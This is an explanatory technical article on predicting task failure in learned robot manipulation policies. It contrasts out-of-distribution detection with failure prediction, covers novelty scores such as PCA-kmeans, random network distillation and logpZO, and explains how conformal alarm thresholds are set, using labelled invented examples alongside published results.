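# Predicting task failure of learned robot policies versus flagging unfamiliar observations

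## Learned robot policies and what a runtime monitor is asked to do

A learned robot policy is a function that turns a robot's observations into actions and is fitted to data instead of written by hand. The observations are usually camera images plus the position of the arm and gripper, and the actions are movement commands. These policies can fold towels, wipe up spills and hang tools on hooks, but they also drop things, miss their grasp and get stuck. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the policy while it runs and can raise an alarm. Some monitors detect situations unlike the training data, while others estimate whether the policy will fail at its task. The two approaches often give different results for the same attempt.

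### Training a policy from demonstrations

Most of these policies are trained by imitation learning, using recordings of people doing the task. A common test case is Square, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to pick up a square nut and put it over a peg. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 200 demonstrations of Square from one experienced operator, who steered the arm remotely. Each moment of a recording pairs an observation (images from an external camera and a wrist camera, and the pose of the gripper) with the action the operator took.

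The simplest way to use such pairs is behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with the observation as input and the operator's action as the target. Its weakness is that the demonstrations are all successes. If a slightly wrong action takes the arm somewhere the operator never took it, the policy has no example of what to do next, and the errors can compound. Mandlekar and colleagues' plain behavior-cloning policy, working from images, completed Square in 62% of attempts. A version with a memory of earlier observations reached 82%.

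A second problem is that people do the same task in different ways. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, give the example of pushing a T-shaped block, which the robot can go round on the left or the right. A policy that learns by minimising squared error tends towards the average of the two routes, which matches neither. A generative policy instead learns a distribution over actions and samples from it.

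Chi and colleagues do this with diffusion. In training, they take a demonstrated action sequence, add random noise to it, and train a network to estimate that noise given the observation. At run time the policy starts from pure noise where the actions should be and cleans it up in rounds:

Aₖ₋₁ = α (Aₖ − γ ε(O, Aₖ, k) + n)

Aₖ is the action sequence with k rounds to go, O is the observation, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, n is a little fresh noise, and α and γ are step sizes that the designer fixes in advance. The robot executes A₀. According to *STEP* (2026), good action sequences typically take nearly 100 rounds, which is slow for a moving arm, but Chi and colleagues used a faster sampler that took 10 rounds and about a tenth of a second. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, but its network learns the direction from noise to actions, and the method usually generates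 actions faster.

The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions generated at once. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, and then the policy takes a new observation and generates another. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps before replanning worked best on most of their tasks, because executing more made the robot slow to react and executing fewer made its motion inconsistent. Their image-based policy averaged 92% success on the Square task over its last ten training checkpoints.

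A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy of the same general kind that also takes an instruction in words. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, describe its input as an image, the robot's own state and a language prompt, and its output as an action chunk. One network can then do many tasks, and a user could type a request for the nut to go on the peg. These large policies still fail often, at least on the harder benchmarks. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, measured success rates of 53.6% and 80.4% for two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The newer π0.5 had a success rate of 48.4% on eight tasks that they selected from a different benchmark.

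### What a rollout looks like

A rollout is one attempt at the task, from the start until the policy succeeds or fails or the time limit runs out. In Chi and colleagues' experiments, Square has a limit of 400 steps. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a flow-matching policy on Square 1,000 times under familiar conditions. It succeeded in 90% of the rollouts, and the successful ones lasted 151 steps on average. They also show six ways in which a single trained policy fails at the task without any change to the scene. The gripper may never pick up the nut, or may lose hold of it early or late, and sometimes the nut reaches the peg but comes to rest tilted upward, downward or only slightly.

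Benchmarks usually count a rollout as a failure if the robot hasn't succeeded when time runs out. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) recorded 262 failures in simulation, all of which ended at the time limit. A robot that drops a nut at step 60 may therefore keep moving for another 340 steps, and the rollout's failure label doesn't show when it went wrong.

### What goes into a monitor and what comes out

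At any point in a rollout, the monitor has the history of observations and the action chunks that the policy generated from them. Xu and colleagues define the monitor as a function from this history to 0 or 1, where 1 flags the rollout as a failure. Most monitors first compute a score. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' notation, the score at time t is s(τₜ), where τₜ is the history up to t. The monitor raises its alarm at the first t for which s(τₜ) exceeds a threshold δ. This t is the detection time, which is infinite if the score never exceeds δ. Designers often set δ by conformal prediction, which uses calibration rollouts to bound the false-alarm rate on new rollouts from the same distribution.

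One false alarm is enough to spoil a good rollout, and the monitor has many chances to raise one. With a new chunk every eight steps, a successful Square attempt of average length contains about 19 decision points. If the monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each, independently, it would interrupt about 17% of the successes. (Real scores are correlated over time, so the true figure would differ, but a threshold that looks strict for one observation can be loose for a whole rollout.)

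After an alarm, the robot can stop, ask a person for help, or switch to a fallback. The person may then take control during the rollout, which is called an intervention. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a fixed script as the fallback: the robot holds still, lowers and opens the gripper if it was holding an object, retracts, and hands control back to the policy. The system in *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) halts the robot, runs a diagnosis, and then chooses among repairs that range from repeating the last movement to making a new plan. In a reel-packing task on a real robot, *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports that 15 of 18 failure events were detected and that the programmed recovery succeeded in 13 of those 15.

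A false alarm also interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded and causes a needless reset. Under Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' cost model for stopping and resetting, even a detector that caught every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts before the needless resets outweighed the savings from stopping early. The limit varies with how often the policy fails and the cost assigned to a reset, but this range is well below many reported false-alarm rates.

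### "Is this unfamiliar?" and "will this attempt fail?"

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. A novelty score rises as an observation becomes less like the training data. Such scores are attractive for monitoring because they require no recorded failures and because unfamiliar situations make policies less reliable.

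A policy may still succeed when its observations are unfamiliar. If someone moves the external camera and the arm still puts the nut on the peg, the change was benign, and stopping the robot would have been a mistake. *EqC* (2026) argues that intervention should depend on whether the policy is failing, since familiar set-ups also produce failures through slipping contacts, blocked views and compounding control errors. Xu and colleagues instead treat failure detection as a form of OOD detection, because a policy trained on successes has no failures in its training data, so a failed trajectory is itself out of distribution. This argument has some merit, since a nut lying on the table halfway through an attempt is an unfamiliar sight even if the attempt started normally. But it shows only that failures look unfamiliar, and a monitor has to predict failure from observations that may be unfamiliar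 for harmless reasons.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) sort rollouts into four groups by whether they succeeded and whether the environment had been altered. They argue that a good failure score should be lower for successes than for failures, even when the success is unfamiliar and the failure is familiar. A score that tracked only whether the environment had been altered would rank those two cases in the opposite order.

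Failure detection raises the alarm once a failure has begun, while failure prediction raises it earlier. If the nut slips at step 90, an alarm at step 95 is detection, and an alarm at step 80 because the grip is off-centre is prediction. In one of Xu and colleagues' Square examples, the score crosses its threshold when the nut leaves the gripper, which is detection. Liu and colleagues aim for prediction. One part of their monitor takes the chunk that the policy proposes, estimates what the scene will look like afterwards, and scores that future scene before the robot moves.

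The literature uses both words loosely. Römer and colleagues use "prediction" for any forecast that the policy would not finish in time if left to run, including one made after the nut has fallen. The start of a failure is partly a matter of judgement, since a policy that drops the nut may pick it up again. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked the moment by hand in each failed rollout. Liu and colleagues avoided choosing a moment by training on a risk target that rises steadily from 0 at the start of a failed rollout to 1 at its end.

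### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A policy makes 100 attempts at Square, 60 from familiar starting conditions and 40 from unfamiliar ones.

| Starting condition | Succeeds | Fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Unfamiliar | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The policy fails 37.5% of the time in unfamiliar conditions and 10% of the time in familiar ones, so novelty helps predict failure. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 40 unfamiliar starts and none of the familiar ones.

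The true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that the monitor flags, here 15 of 21, or 71%. The true negative rate is the share of successful rollouts that it does not flag, here 54 of 79, or 68%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, about 70%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the monitor's 40 alarms, 25 interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded.

Better recognition of unfamiliar starts cannot raise these figures, because the detector already classifies every start correctly. The six failures from familiar starts and the 25 successes from unfamiliar starts count as errors only when the detector is used to predict task failure.

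Detection time is how far into the rollout the first alarm comes, often given as a fraction of the time limit. This detector fires at the very start, so its detection time is 0, which looks ideal. A second invented monitor waits for signs of trouble. It flags 18 of the 21 failures, on average at step 200 of 400, and wrongly flags 4 of the 79 successes. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, but its detection time is 0.5.

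Papers also differ in how they treat missed failures when averaging detection times. Römer and colleagues leave them out, while Liu and colleagues count each as 1, the worst possible value. Counting misses as 1 raises the novelty detector's average from 0 to 0.29 and the other monitor's from 0.5 to 0.57. Detection times from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which convention each paper uses.

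A monitor's accuracy and speed should be judged together. Römer and colleagues point out that a monitor that raises an alarm only at the last step can be very accurate but useless, while one that flags everything at the first step has a perfect detection time. Late alarms do occur in practice. Xu and colleagues tested STAC, an existing monitor that checks whether successive action chunks agree, on the Square task. Its alarms came at step 352 on average, more than 200 steps after a typical success would have finished, so a simple time limit would have caught the failures earlier.

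Römer and colleagues' remedy is timestep-wise accuracy, in which a caught failure counts as 1 minus its detection time instead of as 1. On the invented example, the novelty detector then scores 0.70 and the slower monitor 0.69, although the novelty detector interrupts 25 good attempts and the slower monitor only 4. Which is preferable depends on how disruptive an interruption is and whether step 200 is still early enough to help, and the combined score doesn't capture either.

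Real policies show a similar pattern to the invented table. Xu and colleagues ran their flow-matching policy on three other simulated tasks, first under familiar conditions and then with the external camera raised by 10 cm partway through the attempt. The last two columns are calculated from their success rates, assuming a perfect detector of the raised camera and equal numbers of attempts in each condition.

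| Task | Success, familiar | Success, camera raised | Failures flagged | Successes left alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport (two arms pass a hammer) | 85% | 63% | 71% | 57% |
| Can (put a can in a bin) | 98% | 84% | 89% | 54% |
| Tool Hang (assemble a frame, hang a tool) | 77% | 53% | 67% | 59% |

Balanced accuracy is between 63% and 71%. On the Can task, where the policy rarely fails under familiar conditions, the detector catches most failures but also stops nearly half of the successful runs.

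All of this applies to a detector that sorts whole environments or starting conditions. A detector that scores each observation as it arrives could do better, since it might respond to the fallen nut as well as the moved camera, but it could do worse if the moved camera changes its score more than the fallen nut does.

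## Defining out-of-distribution by its effect on the task

Raising a camera may not hurt a policy's performance, or it may make the policy miss the nut, and the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers both cases. Several researchers have tried to tie the term to performance, so that a change counts as OOD only if the robot or its model does worse. They can define it this way because the field has no agreed definition of OOD data, according to Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. Authors often leave their definition implicit, and it varies by application.

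### Distributional shift and functional uncertainty

Sinha and colleagues separate two ideas that people mix together under the name OOD. One is distributional shift, which is any difference between the distributions that produce the training and test data. They use the example of an imagined delivery drone with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. If engineers train its vision on daytime images and then fly it at night, the images change but the right answer for each image doesn't. If they fly it in a country with more pedestrians, how often each answer occurs changes. If the motors wear out, the same command produces a different movement, so a learned model of the drone's dynamics becomes wrong. This definition suits statements about populations, such as the average error over many flights.

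The other idea is functional uncertainty, which concerns where a particular model is competent. A model can fail on a rare input even when training and test data come from the same distribution, because a finite training set may contain hardly any examples like it. Judging competence also requires a measure of performance, which can be a generic prediction error or something specific to the task, such as how well the drone lands.

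Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should choose the second kind of measure and judge the whole system. If the drone's object detector misses a nearby tree, a collision is much more likely than if it misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, even though the bird may be more unusual. The harm from an error also depends on what the drone is doing, since at high speed a single missed detection can make a collision unavoidable. A monitor therefore has to track how an error passes through planning and control, and it can use sensors that the model doesn't use. Sinha and colleagues offer these points as research questions and don't propose an algorithm.

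*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes one way to build such a system. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, and in this design it also always keeps a backup plan available. The designers first specify how large a perception error the controller can tolerate. They then use an OOD detector to predict when the error exceeds that limit, so the alarm level depends on the controller's tolerance.

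That design requires a perception module with measurable error. Most policies in this field turn images directly into actions, so they have no intermediate estimate to check. The obvious system-level measure for these policies is whether the robot completes the task.

### Comparing costs instead of observations

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, build their definition on that measure. An environment E is everything outside the robot that affects a rollout, such as the object to grasp, the layout of a room or the wind. C_E(π) is the cost, between 0 and 1, that the policy π incurs in one rollout in E. If D is the distribution of training environments and D′ is a new distribution, then D′ is OOD only if

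C_D′(π) > C_D(π)

where each side is the expected cost over that distribution. If the expected cost is equal or lower, D′ counts as in-distribution, however different its images look.

Nobody can compute either expectation exactly, because the designer has only a sample of training environments and the robot meets only a few new ones. Farid and colleagues deal with the training side first. They use PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which gives an upper bound on a policy's expected cost from its cost on a finite sample. The designer starts with a prior distribution P₀ over policies, fixed before looking at the data. Training on m environments turns P₀ into a posterior P, and the designer draws one policy π from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of π on the training distribution is no higher than

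C̄ = C_S(π) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m

C_S(π) is the average cost on the training environments, and D₂ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. The bound is loose when there are few environments or D₂ is large, so training minimises C̄ as a whole and not only the training cost. This bound covers the single policy that the robot will use. Older PAC-Bayes bounds cover the average over all policies in P, so testing such a bound would mean running many different policies in each new environment.

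The robot then runs the policy in n new environments and records the average cost, C_S′. The excess over the bound is τ = max(C_S′ − C̄, 0). Suppose the new distribution were really no worse than the training distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of an average cost at least this high would then be at most

exp(−2nτ²)

This is an upper limit on the p-value whenever C̄ is a valid bound. If this limit is below 0.05, the detector declares the new environments OOD.

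The reverse test uses a lower bound on the training cost and can classify the new environments as in-distribution. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown". Farid and colleagues give a second detector, which subtracts a margin for sampling error from the excess and classifies the environments as OOD if anything remains. The user can set a maximum rate for each kind of wrong classification. But "unknown" doesn't count as wrong, so the detector can stay within both limits while classifying few cases.

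### From mugs to bowls

Farid and colleagues first tested this on a robot arm that chooses a single grasp from an overhead depth image. They trained the policy on 500 simulated mugs. The cost was 0 if the arm lifted the mug by 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise. They report C̄ = 0.1 with δ = 0.01, so they could be 99% confident that the policy would fail on at most a tenth of such mugs. They then tested the policy on bowls instead of mugs.

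If every bowl grasp fails, the average cost is 1 and τ is 0.9. The upper bound on the p-value is about 0.20 after one attempt, 0.04 after two and 0.008 after three, so the detector should declare OOD after the second attempt.

The reported detections came after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm. Four is what the formula gives if one of the first two grasps succeeds and the others fail (0.034). Three is harder to explain. Three straight failures would already have crossed the threshold at the second, and two failures out of three give only 0.15. One possible explanation is that the bound in use was higher than 0.1. With 500 mugs and δ = 0.01, √R in the formula above is at least 0.14 whatever the training cost, and a bound of 0.14 would give 0.052 after two failures and 0.012 after three. (The paper's appendix includes a tighter form of the inequality that could produce 0.1,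 so this isn't certain.)

Detection is quick here because a total failure on bowls is far above the bound. The same formula gives the following numbers for milder cases, with a bound of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.05.

| Observed failure rate in the new environments | Excess τ | Attempts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.9 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 10 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 38 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 150 |

A policy whose failure rate had doubled from 10% to 20% would therefore fail about 30 times before the test detected the change. Raising the camera in Xu and colleagues' Transport task, described in the previous section, increased the failure rate from 15% to 37%. Even with a perfectly tight bound of 0.15, the test would need about 31 rollouts to detect this increase, and 11 or 12 of them would fail.

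In a second grasping experiment with smaller changes, Farid and colleagues trained the policy with mugs placed inside a 10 cm square, then widened the square in steps, with ten mugs at each step on the real arm. The detectors declared OOD at 50 cm on the real arm, and at 40 and 50 cm in simulation. With ten attempts and a bound of 0.1, the p-value test needs at least five failures to declare OOD, so it would not have flagged a placement range that produced four.

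The guarantee also assumes that the batch size was fixed in advance. Checking the result after every bowl increases the chance of a false alarm. Farid and colleagues list a version for environments that arrive one at a time as future work.

### Obstacles, wind and irrelevant changes

In the other experiment, a small drone had to fly through a field of cylindrical obstacles. Its policy takes a depth image and assigns a probability to each of a set of recorded manoeuvres. The cost is 0 if the drone stays at least a chosen distance from every obstacle, and rises towards 1 as the drone gets closer.

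Farid and colleagues compared their detectors with two standard ones that use only the policy's output. Maximum softmax probability takes the probability of the most likely manoeuvre and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliar data. MaxLogit does the same with that manoeuvre's score before the network converts scores into probabilities.

The clearest comparison used fields with four obstacles instead of the nine in training. The expected cost was almost the same (0.02 lower), so these fields were not out-of-distribution by the cost-based definition. Maximum softmax probability flagged 100% of the test sets and MaxLogit flagged 98.6%, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%. The two standard detectors also raised alarms in much easier fields, where the expected cost was 0.3 lower than in training. On new fields from the training distribution, they exceeded the 5% false-alarm rate, while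 the cost-based detectors stayed within it.

In fields slightly harder than the training ones, the two standard detectors flagged more of the test sets than the cost-based detectors did. This is only weak evidence in their favor, because they also flagged nearly everything that was different but harmless.

The comparison is somewhat unequal, however, because the cost-based detectors used the results of ten completed flights, while the other two used only the policy's outputs, which are available before the drone moves. The experiment shows that the policy's confidence was a poor guide to cost on these fields, but not that a better prediction was possible before flying.

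One advantage of using results is that they can reveal changes the policy's observations don't show. Farid and colleagues used a fan to blow air at a real drone at up to about 5 m/s. The policy's depth images don't show wind, so a detector that relies on the policy's output couldn't have detected it. The cost-based detectors' confidence rose with the wind speed, and they declared OOD at full fan speed. They were less successful when the gaps between obstacles were narrower. After ten flights, the p-value detector's confidence was at least 0.81 but below the 0.95 needed for an alarm.

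### Weaknesses of an average-cost definition

The main problem for a runtime monitor is that the costs come from finished rollouts, so the robot has to drop several bowls before the monitor can detect a problem with bowls. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using predicted costs instead, but the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of the predictions.

The definition also applies to a distribution rather than to the current rollout. Once the detector has classified bowls as OOD, it can't identify the ones that the arm could lift. Mugs remain in-distribution even though the bound allows one in ten to fall, and the detector doesn't predict which one. A later section covers work on failure predictors that has produced guarantees for single rollouts.

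Averages can also hide harm. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of attempts in training and is then deployed in new homes, where it fails 2% of the time in four-fifths of the homes and 42% of the time in the rest. The average is still 10%, so the new homes count as in-distribution. The average can also stay the same when failures become more serious but not more common. If the cost is either 0 or 1, a plastic mug that falls on the table counts the same as a glass that breaks over someone's hand. A designer can assign a higher cost to the glass, but a drop in ordinary failures could still offset it in the average.

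"In-distribution" doesn't mean safe either, because the definition only compares a policy's performance with its performance on the training distribution. OpenVLA succeeded in only 53.6% of attempts on the LIBERO-10 tasks mentioned earlier. If those tasks represented its training distribution, a new environment where it failed just as often would count as in-distribution.

Whether an environment counts as OOD also depends on the choice of cost function. In the drone experiment, Farid and colleagues tried distance thresholds from 100 to 1,000 mm. A flight that passes 600 mm from an obstacle has a cost of 0 with a threshold of 500 mm and 0.2 with a threshold of 750 mm. Two designers with the same drone and forest could therefore disagree about whether the forest is OOD because they disagree about how close to an obstacle is too close, which they can state and debate openly.

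### Judging each prediction by whether it is wrong

A definition can also apply to one input at a time. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose one for image classifiers. If f(x) is the model's answer for input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the model's scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope. A perfect monitor rejects every such input and accepts all others, regardless of whether an input resembles the training data. The scope is specific to each model, so retraining a model changes what its monitor should reject.

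Guérin and colleagues first object that the usual definition gives no clear point where OOD begins. They brightened a set of test images in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The images already differ from the originals at the first step, but the classifier still gets four out of five right. They mention that one could call a set of images OOD when accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This is close to Farid and colleagues' definition, but with a fixed threshold instead of a comparison with training. Neither definition determines whether a single image is OOD.

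Their main experiment resembles the invented table in the previous section. They assumed a perfect OOD detector and calculated how well it would catch a classifier's errors, using 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. When the OOD images showed classes that the classifier had never learned, every answer on them was wrong by definition, so the detector rejected no correct answers. Even then, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary test images. With altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and images manipulated to fool the classifier, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and rejected many correct answers.

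Scoring monitors on OOD detection can also produce the wrong ranking. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the model's internal features for the training images and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of the model's errors but didn't stand out at recognising OOD images. They also found that drawing the boxes around only the training images that the model classified correctly raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same definition and notes that the training set, which is in-distribution by convention, often contains misclassified examples.

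This definition doesn't transfer directly to robot policies, because there is usually no single correct action. A robot can push a block round on either side, and it can recover from a clumsy movement. The closest equivalent is to ask at each moment whether the rollout will fail if the policy continues. The answer is known only when the rollout ends, and it depends on later actions as well as the current one.

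### Later definitions

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead want to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution, and they argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that popular detectors measure something else. Some detectors treat high uncertainty as a sign of OOD data, although a model can be uncertain about a familiar input. Others use distance between internal features, which isn't the same as coming from a different distribution either. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data don't remove the resulting errors. Their conclusion is compatible with Guérin and colleagues' view, since a score can help predict mistakes even if it is a poor test of where an input came from.

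Two papers from 2026 apply the idea of model scope to aircraft that use cameras to land. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out of scope if the model's internal representation lacks the features on which its output normally relies. This is meant to catch images that look valid and produce a confident answer for no good reason. The definition doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the system would discard even a correct answer if those features were missing.

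*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) separates three checks. The first tests whether the aircraft is within the operating conditions its designers specified, the second whether the image is unlike the training data, and the third whether the model is making an error. The paper also classifies monitors by the signal they use. Any monitor that reads the model's internal features or outputs counts as a model-scope monitor, even if its inventors called it an OOD detector. Guérin and colleagues had earlier used "OOD" and "model-scope" for ways of evaluating a monitor. Under the newer classification, a monitor can correctly be called model-scope and still be bad at predicting errors.

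Their experiment with a runway detector shows how large that gap can be. The OOD monitor checked four simple properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges. The model-scope monitor was a version of the box method fitted only to correct detections. The figures below are percentages of the images in each test set.

| Test images | Model wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: good answers rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors caught | Model-scope monitor: good answers rejected |
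| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrupted | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Heaviest fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Strongest noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

On uncorrupted images, the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the model-scope monitor rejected fewer than half as many good answers. With strong noise, the model-scope monitor missed nearly all the errors, while the OOD monitor caught them by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues attribute the misses to the model-scope monitor's dependence on the same network that the noise disrupts. They recommend running the OOD monitor first and using the model-scope monitor on the images that remain. In the heaviest fog, however, the OOD monitor rejected 94% of the images that the model could handle.

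## Scoring unfamiliar observations and setting the alarm threshold

A monitor for a robot policy needs a score at every decision point, before the outcome of the rollout is known. Novelty scores can be computed at each of these points because they depend only on what the robot has observed so far. The designer chooses which form of the observation to score and how to measure its distance from familiar observations, then sets the alarm threshold.

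### Raw images, policy features and robot state

In Sorting, a simulated task that Römer and colleagues used, a robot arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. Each observation includes two colour images of 96 by 96 pixels, or 55,296 numbers in total. The policy's encoder compresses the observation into an embedding of 128 numbers, from which the policy generates its actions.

Römer and colleagues compute the score on the policy's embedding of an observation rather than on raw pixels, where any visible change, such as a shadow on the table, would raise it. They argue that anomalies in the embedding are a better sign of failure because the policy acts on the embedding. Because the encoder is already trained, a few successful rollouts are enough to fit a detector on top of it. The drawback is that the monitor can't detect differences that the encoder doesn't capture. For example,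 if a seated nut and a tilted one have nearly the same embedding, no score computed from it will separate them.

Robot state (the arm's pose and the gripper's opening) takes only a few numbers and doesn't change with the lighting, but in the Square task it doesn't show where the nut is. Xu and colleagues join the image features and robot state from the two latest observations, which gives 274 numbers for this task.

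The embedding can also come from a different network. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will see next. This network learns to reconstruct camera images, so its embedding keeps visual detail whether or not the policy uses that detail.

### Distance to cluster centres

Liu, Zhang and colleagues' novelty score, which later papers call PCA-kmeans, is the simplest of the common ones. The designer collects embeddings of familiar observations and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most and discards the rest. K-means clustering then sorts the compressed embeddings into groups (64 in Xu and colleagues' version) and records the centre of each. At run time, the score is the distance from the new observation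 to the nearest centre:

s(O) = minⱼ ‖P h(O) − cⱼ‖

Here h is the encoder, P is the PCA compression and the cⱼ are the centres.

Scoring an observation by its distance from a cluster centre requires no further network training, but it is crude. Clusters vary in width, so a distance that is ordinary in one may be extreme in another. PCA also keeps only the largest variations, so it may discard the small difference between a firm grip and a slipping one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used this score alongside a classifier that they had trained on the moments before people intervened.

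### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) uses prediction error instead of distance. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, developed it to reward game-playing programs for reaching new places. One neural network, the target, has random weights that never change. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on familiar data. The score is the error that remains:

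s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

where g is the target and f is the predictor. The target's outputs have no meaning. They only give the predictor something to learn, and it learns best where it has many examples.

Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

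In principle the predictor could learn to copy the target everywhere, which would make the score low on unfamiliar data too. Burda and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that ordinary training didn't generalise that far in the digit test. The designer also has to rescale the inputs, because a frozen random network can't adapt to them and may otherwise give almost the same output for everything.

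Römer and colleagues apply RND to the policy's embedding, with a four-layer target and a six-layer predictor that they fit on 10 to 50 successful rollouts. Xu and colleagues' version also takes the proposed action chunk as input, so its score can rise when the scene is familiar but the action is unusual. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) describes a training method in which an expert takes over from the policy based on RND. The policy gets control back only after a set number of consecutive familiar frames.

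### Mapping the observation back to noise

Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, uses flow matching to turn observations into noise. In training, they pair an observation O with noise Z from a standard normal distribution and pick a point between the two, O[s] = O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1. A network f learns to output the direction Z − O from that point. For a new observation, the monitor takes one step in the learned direction and squares the length of the result:

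Z_O = O + f(O, 0), score = ‖Z_O‖²

The flow should carry familiar observations to ordinary noise. The log density of standard normal noise is a constant minus ½‖Z_O‖², so a large norm suggests an unfamiliar observation. The density of the observation itself includes another term for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along the way. Xu and colleagues also tested a score with that term, but the term is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

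Taking a single step, however, changes what the score measures. If the monitor followed the flow in many small steps, it would turn a familiar Square observation into 274 roughly normal numbers, with a squared norm of about 274. With one step, the result should be close to zero. Flow matching usually draws the noise Z independently of the observation O, and the noise averages to zero, so the best prediction of Z − O from O alone is −O. A perfectly trained network would therefore give Z_O = 0 for every familiar observation. In practice, the score is the network's error in producing −O, which makes it more like RND than like a density. It can still be a good novelty score, since the network should be most accurate where it had training examples.

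Results reported for "logpZO" in different papers may come from different monitors. *ActProbe* (2026) fits its baseline of that name to action sequences, whereas Xu and colleagues' score takes only observations.

### How the three scores compare

Römer and colleagues tested versions of all three on the same rollouts, many of which had altered objects or starting positions. The figures are balanced accuracies, and the last column shows their own method.

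| Task | PCA-kmeans | logpZO | RND on policy features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting (simulated) | 56% | 67% | 59% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 75% | 69% | 70% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 65% | 65% | 72% |
| Pushing a chair to a table (real) | 50% | 92% | 80% |
| Average | 61% | 69% | 67% |

The best score differs from task to task. On the chair task, PCA-kmeans raised an alarm at the start of every rollout, including the successful ones, while logpZO caught every failure and raised no alarm on 83% of the successes. On the T-shaped block task, logpZO caught only 17% of the failures. Each real task had just 20 test rollouts, so chance may explain part of the differences on those tasks. Römer and colleagues also chose each score's threshold type and smoothing window based on performance on these same tasks,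 which somewhat inflates all the figures.

### A constant threshold from successful rollouts

A score of 274 means nothing until the designer knows what scores successful rollouts produce. Suppose the policy has completed Square 19 times, and the designer wants at most 10% of future successes to trigger an alarm. For each of the 19 rollouts, the designer computes the score at every decision point and keeps the highest. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these 19 maxima, where

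k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

with n the number of successes, α the target rate, and the brackets meaning "round up". Here k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest maximum.

If a 20th success comes from the same distribution, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 maxima are sorted from lowest to highest, ignoring ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%. This 10% covers all the decision points in a rollout because the method ranks whole rollouts by their highest score.

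With a 5% target, the same 19 successes give k = 19, so the threshold is the highest score that any of them reached. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) reports this set-up, with 19 successful rollouts per task.

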